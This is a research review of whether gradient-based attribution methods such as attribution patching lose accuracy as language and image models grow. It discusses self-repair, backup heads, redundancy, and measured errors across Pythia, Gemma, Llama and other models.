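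Jin and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial set of facts and rules to see how the pattern arises. In the largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, the top 5% of components held 27.5% of the energy at the start, 31.8% after about 1,300 steps and 27.8% after 5,000. Concentration rose while the model was learning the task and fell once it had mastered it. In this model, the top 5% also held a larger share for familiar kinds of rule combinations than for memorised facts, and a larger share still for unfamiliar combinations, with a total difference of about half a percentage point. In the smaller models, the share was at most 0.15 points higher for unfamiliar combinations than for memorised facts, with no steady rise across the three groups. The largest model was also more concentrated overall than the smaller ones after 1,500 to 2,500 steps, but because concentration peaks and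 then falls, the difference may only reflect different stages of learning.

This much concentration should hardly affect the final normalisation. If 5% of the components hold 30% of the energy, setting them to zero reduces the root mean square by only 16%. A massive activation, by contrast, can hold over 99.9% of the energy.

### Concentration and attribution error

None of these studies compares concentration with attribution error, so the link between them is untested. Kramár and colleagues measured attribution errors for neurons in Pythia models, but not how those errors varied with sparsity. Because they attributed effects to neuron outputs, their results exclude the error from each neuron's own activation function. Correcting for cancellation between effects reduced the largest false negatives among neurons in Pythia-12B, which suggests that flat activation functions were not the main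 cause of those errors.

Researchers could test the link with the same pairs of prompts. For each patch to a head or the residual stream, they would count the later neurons it switches on or off and record how much it changes the root mean square before each layer. If the errors occur mostly in patches that change these two quantities a lot, the mechanism is real. Whether the errors get worse with model size would then depend on how often ordinary patches cause such changes in larger models, which neither sparsity nor the size of the largest activation measures.

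## How does redundancy hide a component, and do larger models have more of it?

When two parts of a model do the same job, each can mask the other's effect in both gradient attribution and single-part patching. Larger models have more heads working on a given behaviour, but in the most controlled comparison of model sizes, the larger models made up for a smaller share of the loss when important heads stopped working.

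### Two positions with the same information

Redundancy can occur inside a single attention head. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and illustrate it with a head whose attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 at positions with values 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. Lowering the first position's score moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The output falls only if both scores drop far enough for the third position to gain weight.

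Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a numerical version needs scores such as 8, 8 and 0, which give the third position a weight of 0.00017. Lowering either of the first two scores by 16 reduces the output by 0.00017, but lowering both by 16 reduces it by 0.999, about 3,000 times the sum of the separate effects.

The gradient misses this because each term in the softmax gradient formula is proportional to gⱼ − gₖ, the difference between what two positions contribute. The first two positions contribute equally, so g₁ − g₂ is zero and moving weight between them doesn't change the output. The term for the third position isn't zero, but it is multiplied by that position's tiny weight, so the slope for each of the first two scores is only 0.00008.

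Edin and colleagues turn this into a general bound. They choose a small threshold ε and assume that g is the same at every position with a weight above ε. For any of those positions,

|∂M/∂zⱼ| ≤ ε pⱼ Σₖ |gⱼ − gₖ|

where the sum covers only the positions with weights of ε or less. The proof follows from the formula, because the terms for the heavily weighted positions cancel and every remaining term has a weight of at most ε. In a long text this bound can be loose, since the sum may cover thousands of positions. The same argument gives a tighter limit, which is pⱼ times the combined weight of the neglected positions times the largest difference in g. The values at the attended positions don't have to be identical, as long as they affect the output metric equally.

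This differs from saturation, where a head attends to only one position. In the example, the slope of the first weight with respect to its own score is 0.25, the highest possible, so a small change in the score moves attention. The head's entropy is about 0.69, while a saturated head's is near zero. Attention self-repair needs at least two attended positions, so if larger models concentrate more heads on a single token, self-repair should become rarer in those heads and saturation more common.

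A key patch at one of the two positions changes only one score, so activation patching and the gradient both show almost no effect. A query patch changes all the scores at once. If it lowers the scores at both positions by 16, the output drops by 0.999, but the gradient predicts a drop of 0.003. Attention self-repair can therefore hide a key from both methods, whereas a query can be an ordinary false negative, with an effect that patching finds and the gradient misses.

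To see how common this is, Edin and colleagues examined instruction-tuned language models. They took the top 1% of attention weights, ranked by weight times g, and kept the cases where at least two positions had weights above 0.01. They counted a case as self-repair if the standard deviation of g across those positions was less than a tenth of its mean. Every input contained such cases, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In Llama 3.2 1B, disabling the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of disabling each separately.

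These counts can't show whether redundancy grows with model size. More heads, more layers and longer texts all add attention weights, so the count can rise even if the share of redundant cases stays the same. The thresholds are also arbitrary, and Edin and colleagues chose them only to get a countable set of examples.

### Heads and layers that compensate

Components also compensate for each other. In the best-known case, the smallest GPT-2 completes the sentence about John, Mary and the bag, and three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, disabled all three, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while eight backup heads almost tripled their combined contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68.

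Disabling the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues also disabled the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs, which increased the damage by a further 0.57 logits. The backups' response therefore causes much of the recovery.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. It compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the researchers replace the layer's output with one from another prompt and let the later layers respond. On 1,209 factual prompts, the direct effect was usually larger. Without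 compensation, the total effect should be at least as large, because replacing one layer's output could also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

The later layers made up for much of the loss. A later attention layer raised the logit more than before, and late feed-forward layers that normally lower the logit lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these two changes together offset about 70% of the loss. Earlier researchers had suggested that backup heads come from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

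When a component is disabled, weaker suppression can look like a backup even though no other component has taken over its job. Rushing and Nanda (2024) give the arithmetic in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Suppose one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Disabling the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2's name task to two heads that normally suppress the predicted name. The backup heads, by contrast, raise the name's logit when they attend to it, but the name movers' output makes them attend to it less.

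Layer normalisation can compensate even when no later component responds. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it makes the stream's vector shorter. The final normalisation then divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda write the change in the right token's logit as

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

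where S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after the removal, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

They estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They calculated this from the 2% of tokens on which each head matters most, capping every token's percentage between 0 and 100, and they treat it as a rough indication. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The two percentages measure different things, and Ahmad and colleagues changed only one or two neurons at a time, which may alter the length of the residual stream much less than disabling a head.

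Earlier work had studied self-repair on narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda disabled individual attention heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models of different sizes, but reported no trend with size. The repair was usually partial and varied widely. For the same head, later components might restore almost nothing at one token and more than was lost at another.

### Compensation in proportion to the loss

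A gradient includes the effect of self-repair only if small changes trigger it. If a later component cancels 70% of whatever a head adds, it responds to even a tiny change in the head's output, so gradient attribution and patching both measure only 30% of what the head adds. If a backup component responds only after a large loss, the gradient leaves out that response and gives the head a higher score than patching does. That score would then be closer to the head's contribution in the undisturbed model.

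Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models that had to judge whether statements were true. They found one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the signal for the verdict, and varied that signal by a factor λ. At λ = 1 the neurons had their normal values, at 0 they had values midway between those for a true and a false statement, and at −1 they had the values for the opposite verdict. Over this range, the contribution of a later component r was close to a straight line:

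E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Of 81 components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, so those components supported the correct verdict more, or opposed it less, as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between. A backup that stayed idle until the signal was nearly gone would not fit such a line.

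Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for "true" and "false", so these proportions may not hold for the whole model. But they found the same linear pattern in seven of the ten GPT-2 heads they could test on the name task. Gong and colleagues' figures also suggest that the backup heads in that task are partly active before anything is disabled, contributing 0.57 logits.

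Some correction also happens when no component is disabled. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote to the residual stream. The cosine similarity between the two layers' outputs averaged about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. The correction grew roughly in proportion to the previous layer's output. It appeared in five of seven model families and at different scales, but not in GPT-2, so it can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

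### Single effects and joint effects

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes three ways a component's inputs can combine, named after logic gates. The table uses a simple version to show how a gradient can exactly match single-part tests and still be misleading. In it, x₁ and x₂ are 1 when a part is present and 0 when it is missing, and the effects are drops in output.

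| Combination | Gradient estimate for each part | Removing one part | Removing both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER: x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| OR: x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the gradient estimate equals the effect of removing one part, because each formula is linear in x₁ and in x₂ separately. But the two estimates add up to the joint effect only for the ADDER; they overstate it for the AND and miss it completely for the OR. The paper found matching behaviour in language model circuits. Removing one connection of an AND did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one connection of an OR did little damage.

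A researcher who ranks components by gradient and patches the top ones will miss both parts of an OR. Patching every component individually would miss them too. To find them, the researcher has to disable one and then test the other.

Gong and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct a backup component and an irrelevant one that have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when disabled alone. Once another part of the model is missing, only the backup matters. No score based only on those three measurements in the intact model can distinguish the two components.

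They then tested how well several scores could pick out GPT-2's eight backup heads from 141 candidates. They report the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. Disabling each head alone gave an AUC of 0.603, and attribution patching gave 0.650. When they measured how much each head's effect grew after the name movers were removed, the AUC rose to 0.941. Making the same comparison with a gradient method gave 0.938, so the gradient was accurate enough to find the backups when it was used in both states of the model.

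Whether a low score counts as an error depends on what the score is used for. Edin and colleagues use the analogy of two soldiers who both shoot a prisoner. Stopping either soldier alone wouldn't save the prisoner, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither was responsible. Measuring the effect of removing one head is enough to predict what happens when that head fails, but explaining how the model produces its answer also requires measuring the effect of removing the heads together.

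Rushing and Nanda argue that partial self-repair need not ruin a search for circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they would still stand out even if later components made up for much of their lost effect. But the search may misclassify components near the cut-off, and on some narrow tasks the repair may be complete.

### Self-repair at different model sizes

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured self-repair in six Pythia models on the same name task. They looked for "retrieval" heads, which attend to the right name or link the two mentions of the repeated one. Disabling the same number of heads in each model would have done different amounts of damage. They therefore disabled the top-ranked retrieval heads until the lost direct contribution was about 0.8 logits, and measured how far the right name's lead actually fell.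 Call the lost contribution D and the fall in the lead H. The share restored by the rest of the model is

(D − H) / D

The table gives this share, calculated from their results. It also gives the number of retrieval heads and backup heads, and the share of the model's heads that each group makes up. The backup heads are the smallest group that accounts for 90% of the helpful response from the remaining attention heads.

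| Model | All heads | Retrieval heads | Backup heads | Loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 98 (26%) | 9 (2.3%) | 108% |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 27 (21%) | 1 (0.8%) | 128% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 105 (27%) | 14 (3.6%) | 104% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1,024 | 283 (28%) | 19 (1.9%) | 46% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 266 (26%) | 32 (3.1%) | 32% |
| Pythia 12B | 1,440 | 389 (27%) | 34 (2.4%) | 32% |

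The three smaller models restored more than the whole loss, so they favoured the right name slightly more after the damage than before. The two largest restored about a third of the loss. More heads responded in the larger models, but mostly because those models have more heads. The share of heads that retrieve names is close to a quarter at most sizes, and the share that act as backups has no clear trend. The 1B model, which has fewer heads than the 410M model, also has fewer of both types.

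Less suppression explains part of the decline. In the 410M model, two suppressing heads normally lower the right name's lead by about 1.1 logits, so their output can shrink a great deal when the retrieval heads fail. In the 12B model, the figure is only 0.2. The other attention heads also restored less on balance, making up for about 80% of the remaining loss in the 410M model and 9% in the 12B model.

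The backup heads in the 12B model still matter. When Gupta and colleagues prevented them from responding, the right name's lead fell by a further 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the remaining attention heads had been only 0.07. Some heads may therefore increase the lead while others reduce it, but they have not tested this explanation.

For this task, removing the retrieval heads from a larger Pythia model gives a more accurate picture of what they contribute. This goes against the idea that redundancy makes attribution worse as models grow. But the evidence covers only one type of sentence and one training run per model size. The restored share also falls abruptly between 1.4B and 2.8B, so it is hard to infer a smooth trend from six models.

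Gupta and colleagues found a similar result when they weakened the retrieval heads without disabling them, by storing the heads' weights with only 4 bits of precision. The proportion of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 0.55 in Pythia 410M to 0.91 in Pythia 12B. In the OPT family, it rose from 0.41 at 125 million parameters to 0.98 at 6.7 billion.

### More parts or more duplicates

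Other studies find that larger models use more components but don't show that those components are redundant. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of a model's performance on each of four simple tasks. Across Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the number of heads and feed-forward steps in the circuit rose with model size, with correlations from 0.6 to 0.9. A larger model has more components, so its circuit could grow without taking up a larger share of the model.

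Tigges and colleagues found their circuits with a gradient-based search, which may miss redundant components. When either of two components is enough on its own, the search can give both a score near zero. A circuit can also reach 80% of the model's normal performance without including every backup.

They did find that heads could replace one another during training. In Pythia 160M, one head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance on the task stayed stable. This shows that several heads could learn the same job. But the model's weights were changing throughout, so it isn't evidence that a trained model would compensate immediately if a head failed.

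*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compares Pythia models with 14 million and 410 million parameters on a test involving words with several meanings. Disabling heads reduced the smaller model's score about 30 times as much as the larger model's. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, so if the work were spread evenly with no redundancy, each head would matter about one-sixteenth as much. Redundancy could account for at most the remaining factor of about two, and the models may also divide the work differently.

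Larger models look more redundant in studies that remove whole layers. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy. Models with more layers were more robust. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) compares models by the fraction of layers removed, which partly corrects for their different depths. Performance held up until 20% to 55% of the layers were gone, and larger models such as Llama 2 70B tended to tolerate more. The paper suggests that small models may have trained for longer relative to their size, leaving fewer spare parameters, or that deep models may simply be able to lose more layers.

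Even very large models have some layers that the others cannot replace. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) tested 80-layer models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, and found that removing one of the first few layers could raise perplexity above 10,000. It also found that changing where normalisation takes place made removing other early layers more damaging. Redundancy between layers therefore depends on a model's design as well as its size.

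Tests of particular behaviours give mixed results. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled heads in models that write code, starting with those that contributed most to a task. On one task, both the 3-billion and the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed after losing about 200 heads, and on another after losing about 400. When it started instead with the heads that counted most against the right answer, the larger model withstood the loss of about twice as many as the smaller one.

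*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that several circuits in Llama 2 7B write the same answer simultaneously during step-by-step reasoning. But *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found no strong, compact backup in any of four models after removing the circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things. That search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many components.

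A model's tolerance to losing one layer is therefore weak evidence of redundancy. If a deep model divides its work among many layers, each layer matters less even when none duplicates another. Removing several layers together can distinguish divided work from duplicated work. The damage should roughly equal the sum of the damage from removing each layer alone if the work is divided, and exceed that sum if layers can replace one another. The pruning results look more like replacement, because accuracy stays high and then drops suddenly to chance. But damage can grow steadily while accuracy stays high, because an answer counts as correct until its logit falls below a competitor's.

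## Does the measured error of gradient attribution rise with model size?

The error of gradient attribution does not rise consistently with size in language models of up to 12 billion parameters. In some comparisons within a model family, the larger model has more error, while in others it has the same amount or less. The task, the kind of patch and the error metric all affect the result at least as much as model size does.

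### Three tasks in six models

Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with activation patching on attention heads in three tasks. In the name task, the model completes a sentence like the one about John, Mary and the bag, and the altered prompt swaps the names. In the date task, the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should complete the second year so that it is later than the first. In the factual task, it completes a factual statement. For the date and factual tasks, they made the altered prompt by putting a random token in position 3.

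The output metric was always the log-probability of the correct next token. The table gives the relative error on the five heads with the largest true effects.

| Model | Attention heads | Names | Dates | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 144 | 18.07% | 44.06% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 22.34% | 35.68% | 68.65% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 14.80% | – | 41.57% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 16.53% | – | 51.71% |
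| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 19.78% | 19.51% | 53.19% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 672 | – | – | 60.82% |

Zhang and Wang also list an error of 7.41% for Gemma-2-2B on the dates task. That task needs two-digit numbers to be single tokens, but Gemma's tokenizer splits them. The figure also matches the model's median error over all heads, so it may not be a top-five error.

The errors on names do not follow model size, and those on dates fall as models get larger. Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B are the only models with usable figures for all three tasks, and Llama has the lower error on each, although it is about 20 times the size. If Pythia-410M is excluded, the error on the factual task rises with each increase in model size, from 41.57% to 60.82%, but this trend covers only four models from three families.

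The error depends much more on the task than on the model. Every model tested on both names and facts had about three times as much error on facts as on names, while on either task the errors of different models differ by a factor of 1.7 at most.

Zhang and Wang also chose some of the combinations of model and task to test their theory of where attribution patching fails, so the sample is not neutral. They expected a high error for Pythia-410M on names and a low one for GPT-2. In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that adding the curvature term to the estimate more than doubled the error, so the worst result in the study came from one of its smallest models.

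### Two families at two sizes

Comparing models within a family removes several of these differences. Gemma 2 is the only family in the table with two sizes, and the factual task is the only one used to test both. On that task, the error is 9 percentage points higher in the 9-billion-parameter model than in the 2-billion-parameter one. The two models share a tokenizer and a basic design, and Zhang and Wang used 55 prompts for each.

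The larger Gemma has 42 layers and the smaller one has 26, so a patch in an early layer of the larger model passes through more nonlinear functions on its way to the output. That could explain the higher error, but part of the difference may come from how the relative error is calculated. Suppose attribution patching underestimates every effect by half, and the smallest effect in each model is zero. If the five largest effects in one model are 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the relative error is 40%. If they are 1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 in another model, it is 15%. The estimates are equally poor in both models, but the relative error is higher in the first because several heads have effects close to the largest.

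The top five heads are 2.4% of all heads in the smaller Gemma and 0.7% in the larger one. If true effects are spread more evenly across the leading heads in the larger model, its error score would rise even if the estimates were equally good. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the distribution of true effects in the two models.

Zhang and Wang also measured errors for neurons in two sizes of Pythia, which have the same training data and tokenizer. They sampled neurons in every layer and took the median relative error.

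| Part patched | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron inputs | 35.2% (31.1–39.3%) | 35.4% (31.6–39.2%) |
| Neuron outputs | 4.3% (3.7–4.9%) | 6.2% (5.4–7.0%) |

Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The error for neuron inputs, which includes the effect of the curve in each neuron's own activation function, is the same at both model sizes, but a correction for curvature removed less of it in the larger model (56% versus 67%). The error for neuron outputs is almost 50% larger in the larger model, and the intervals do not overlap.

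The increase for neuron outputs is clearer evidence of an effect of size, because only the rest of the network can cause that error. It is consistent with extra layers adding curvature, since Pythia-2.8B has 32 layers and Pythia-410M has 24. But an error of 6% would rarely hide an important neuron. These errors are medians over all sampled neurons, most of which probably have little effect on the output.

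### Typical heads and important heads

The median error over all heads can give a very different picture from the top-five error. The median was 4.1% in Pythia-410M, 5.1% in GPT-2, 5.4% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7.4% in Gemma-2-2B. Pythia-410M has the lowest median of the four but the highest top-five error in the study, so its errors are concentrated in the heads that researchers most want to find.

When researchers use attribution patching to make a shortlist, rankings matter more than error sizes. Zhang and Wang used Kendall's τ to measure how well the estimated ranking of heads matched the true one. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of heads that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. On the name task, it was 0.57 in GPT-2, 0.35 in Pythia-410M, 0.65 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.41 in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's score means that about 70% of pairs were in the right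 order.

The two models with the most heads had the lowest agreement. A likely reason is that most heads in a large model have almost no effect on a given task, so their ranking is mostly noise. Disagreement about how to rank these heads doesn't matter if the goal is only to find the most important ones.

Gradient attribution identified the top five heads slightly less accurately in the larger models. On the name task, the five heads with the highest estimates for a prompt included on average 88% of the true top five in GPT-2, 82% in Pythia-410M, 87% in Gemma-2-2B and 78% in Llama. Llama's result is arguably no worse than GPT-2's, because Llama has seven times as many heads to choose from.

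The five highest estimates for a single factual prompt included only 31% of the heads that mattered most in Pythia-410M, 47% in Gemma-2-2B and 46% in Llama. There was no sign that the largest model was worst.

A longer shortlist solves most of the problem on names. Zhang and Wang averaged the scores over prompts before ranking the heads, and their ranking scores imply that the five highest estimates included all of the true top five in GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, four in Gemma-2-2B and three in Llama. But the 20 highest estimates contained 19, 18, 20 and 18 of the true top 20. A researcher who directly patched only those 20 heads would miss at most two of the true top 20 in any of these models, and would avoid having to patch all 1,024 heads in Llama.

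### The patch and the output metric

The measured error varies substantially with the choice of patch, even within the same model. In Gemma-2-2B, the median error over all heads was 7.4% when the altered prompt contained a random token, 16.1% when the patch came from an unrelated prompt, and 18.3% when the patch set the head's output to zero. In Pythia-1B, the median was 12.8% for patches from another prompt and 42.6% in a small random-token run where the patches happened to be unusually large.

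Raw patch size is hard to compare between models because a unit of activation doesn't mean the same thing in each. The median patch to a head was 0.73 units long in GPT-2 and 4.81 in Gemma-2-2B. If the output bent equally fast in both, the leading error would be about 43 times as large in Gemma, and about 6.6 times as large relative to the estimated effect. But the curvature changes about seven times more slowly per unit in Gemma, and Gemma's error on names is slightly lower than GPT-2's. So a larger model with longer activation vectors can have larger patches without having less accurate estimates.

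The measured error also depends on the output metric. For neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found an error of 33.3% when they measured the effect on the correct token's logit and 40.9% when they used its log-probability. That difference is nearly as large as the one between the two Gemma models.

A log-probability can also saturate as models improve. Its slope with respect to the correct token's logit is 1 − P, where P is the probability of the correct token. If a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and a large one gives it 0.99, the slope drops from 0.2 to 0.01. A gradient on the original prompt will badly underestimate the effect of any patch that makes the large model change its answer, even if the rest of the model, including attention, is as easy to approximate as in the small one. The smaller slope shrinks all the estimates by the same factor,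 so it affects their size much more than their order.

Model families also use different tokenizers, so the third position may hold a different word in each family, and the random replacement tokens come from different vocabularies. The Gemma and Pythia comparisons avoid this problem, which is a good reason to give them more weight than comparisons between families.

### The cost of finding the top parts in Pythia

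Kramár and colleagues compared four sizes of Pythia, with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. Write C_K for the number of forward passes needed to find the K parts with the largest true effects by working down the estimated ranking. A perfect ordering needs K, so they summarise a method's performance as

relative cost = exp( Σ (1/K) log(C_K / K) / Σ (1/K) )

where both sums run over K. This is a geometric average of the ratio C_K/K, with more weight on short lists. A perfect ordering has a relative cost of 1. Suppose a researcher wants the top three parts, and attribution patching puts the most important one first, the third most important second, and the second most important ninth. Finding the top one takes one pass, and finding the top two or three takes nine. Leaving out the passes needed for the estimates themselves, the relative cost is about 1.8.

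They tested neurons and attention parts separately. Their prompts included the Barcelona and Beijing pair, a pair of name sentences and a random pair of texts from Pythia's training data. They also used 120 pairs of name sentences and 100 pairs that test whether the model chooses "a" or "an". Attribution patching needed fewer passes than the alternatives they tried, which included patching random subsets or fixed blocks of parts and then narrowing the search. It was only somewhat less effective on the random texts, where probably no clear circuit accounts for the difference between the prompts.

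They conclude that the method is applicable across these sizes, but draw no conclusion about whether it needs more compute as size increases. Attribution patching can still be the best available method in a 12-billion-parameter model even if it is less accurate there, because the alternatives may be worse there too. The study is therefore stronger evidence that attribution patching stays useful as models grow than that it stays equally accurate.

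A rise in relative cost would also be ambiguous, because it could come from a longer list of queries rather than from worse estimates. Pythia-12B has 1,440 heads and Pythia-410M has 384. If a low estimate puts an important query a tenth of the way down the list in both models, finding it takes 3.75 times as many passes in the larger one, for prompts of the same length.

The choice of prompts doesn't clearly favour smaller or larger models. Kramár and colleagues picked the Barcelona pair and the random pair so that the smallest model would predict them well. Larger models are probably more confident on the same texts, which flattens the log-probability, but this should have little effect on a score based on rankings.

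The direction of the patch could matter more. On the name task in Pythia-12B, their corrected version of attribution patching did notably worse when they copied activations from the original prompt into the altered one, and they had no satisfactory explanation for the drop.

### Attributions to words

Edin and colleagues compared model sizes within three families on a different problem, scoring the words of a text. They used six datasets and seven instruction-tuned models, and kept only texts that every model classified correctly. In their versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they replace words with blanks one at a time until no words are left, and average the relative drop in the output over these steps. Comprehensiveness starts with the highest-scoring words, and sufficiency with the lowest-scoring ones.

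On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the comprehensiveness score of integrated gradients was 0.51 in Gemma-2 2B and 0.20 in Gemma-2 9B. The score of gradient times input fell from 0.09 to 0.00. There was no such fall in the Llama or Qwen models. Integrated gradients scored 0.20, 0.52 and 0.40 in Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and its score rose from 0.00 in Qwen2.5 1.5B to 0.48 in Qwen2.5 3B.

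Comprehensiveness depends on the model as well as the method, because confidence drops more easily in some models than in others, whichever words are removed. Subtracting sufficiency removes part of this dependence. If a method ranked words at random, removing its top words would lower confidence as much on average as removing its bottom ones, so the difference would be zero in any model. The table shows this difference, averaged over the six datasets in Edin and colleagues' results. Higher is better, and GIM is their corrected gradient method.

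| Model | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | −0.42 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2 9B | −0.34 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | −0.26 | −0.19 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −0.31 | −0.13 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.22 | −0.60 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.07 | −0.04 | 0.29 |

Gradient times input did worse than a random ranking in all seven models. Removing the words it scored lowest hurt the output more than removing those it scored highest. The method was already failing at 1 billion parameters, so its poor results in larger models are weak evidence about the effect of scale.

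Integrated gradients became much worse with model size in Gemma, better in Qwen, and first better and then worse in Llama. The method failed almost completely in Qwen2.5 1.5B, where its comprehensiveness was 0.03 or less on five of the six datasets. The apparent effect of scale therefore depends on which model family is studied.

GIM is the only one of the three methods whose score falls with size in every family. In Gemma, the metric could explain the fall. The average of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which roughly measures how much missing words lower the model's performance in general, dropped by about a quarter between 2B and 9B for all three methods. GIM's score fell by about the same proportion, so its rankings may be just as good in the larger model. The score for integrated gradients fell by 70%, more than this effect can explain.

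In Llama, the larger models were more sensitive to missing words, so lower sensitivity can't explain why GIM's score fell from 0.42 to 0.17. Most of the fall came from sufficiency, because the 8B model lost more of its confidence when only low-scoring words were missing. GIM may have misjudged those words, or the model may react badly to long runs of blanks, in which case even a perfect ranking would score poorly.

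This is the most consistent decline with size in any of these comparisons, but GIM's tuning weakens the evidence. Edin and colleagues chose its main setting from results on Gemma-2 2B, one of the smaller models, and that setting may suit larger models less well. The 8B Llama also comes from a different release than the two smaller Llamas.

### Explanations of image models

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared 11 image classifiers with 6.9 million to 302.8 million parameters. They applied five explanation methods, four of them based on gradients, to two sets of chest X-rays and a set of pet photographs, and compared the results with masks that people had drawn around the diseased area or the animal. Nearly all the pet photographs and most images in one X-ray set had a mask, but only 2,669 of the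 12,047 images in the other X-ray set did. They used two measures of agreement. For the first, they selected each explanation's highest-scoring pixels, as many as the mask contains, and calculated the share that fell inside the mask. For the second, they measured whether positive scores fell inside the mask and negative ones outside.

Of 90 statistical tests for differences between model sizes within a family, 48 showed no significant difference. The largest model scored highest in 11, and a smaller one matched or beat it in the other 31. Most of the significant differences were small. On the pet photographs, for example, integrated gradients placed 34.7% of the top pixels inside the mask in ResNet-18 and 34.8% in ResNet-101, a network of the same type with almost four times as many parameters.

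An effect of model size would be hard to detect in these scores. The masks cover 29.7% of the average pet photograph, so randomly chosen pixels would score about 30%. On one set of X-rays, where the masks cover 1.4% of the image, no gradient method scored above 3.3%.

The study also tests plausibility more than faithfulness, because the masks show where people expect the evidence to be, which may not be the part of the image the model uses. If a large classifier recognises a cat by the sofa behind it, an accurate explanation highlights the sofa and gets a low score.

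Cedro and Chlebus came closer to measuring faithfulness when they reset ten randomly chosen layers of a trained model and measured how much its explanations changed. An explanation that reflects what the model has learned should change a great deal. For most methods, explanations changed more in the largest convolutional networks than in the smallest. In the two vision transformers, explanations from four of the five methods changed more in the smaller model. Resetting ten layers may disturb a deep network differently from a shallow one, so neither result settles how size affects faithfulness.

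The study has one strength that the language model comparisons lack. Cedro and Chlebus trained most of their models themselves with the same procedure and repeated every run with three random seeds. Differences between the smaller and larger convolutional networks are therefore unlikely to come from different training data or one unusual run.

### The range of sizes tested

The patching comparisons cover language models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters, and the word attributions cover models with 1 to 9 billion. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is more than 200 times as large as the largest of these. Kramár and colleagues say they can't rule out qualitatively different behaviour in the largest models, and Zhang and Wang leave models above 9 billion parameters to future work.

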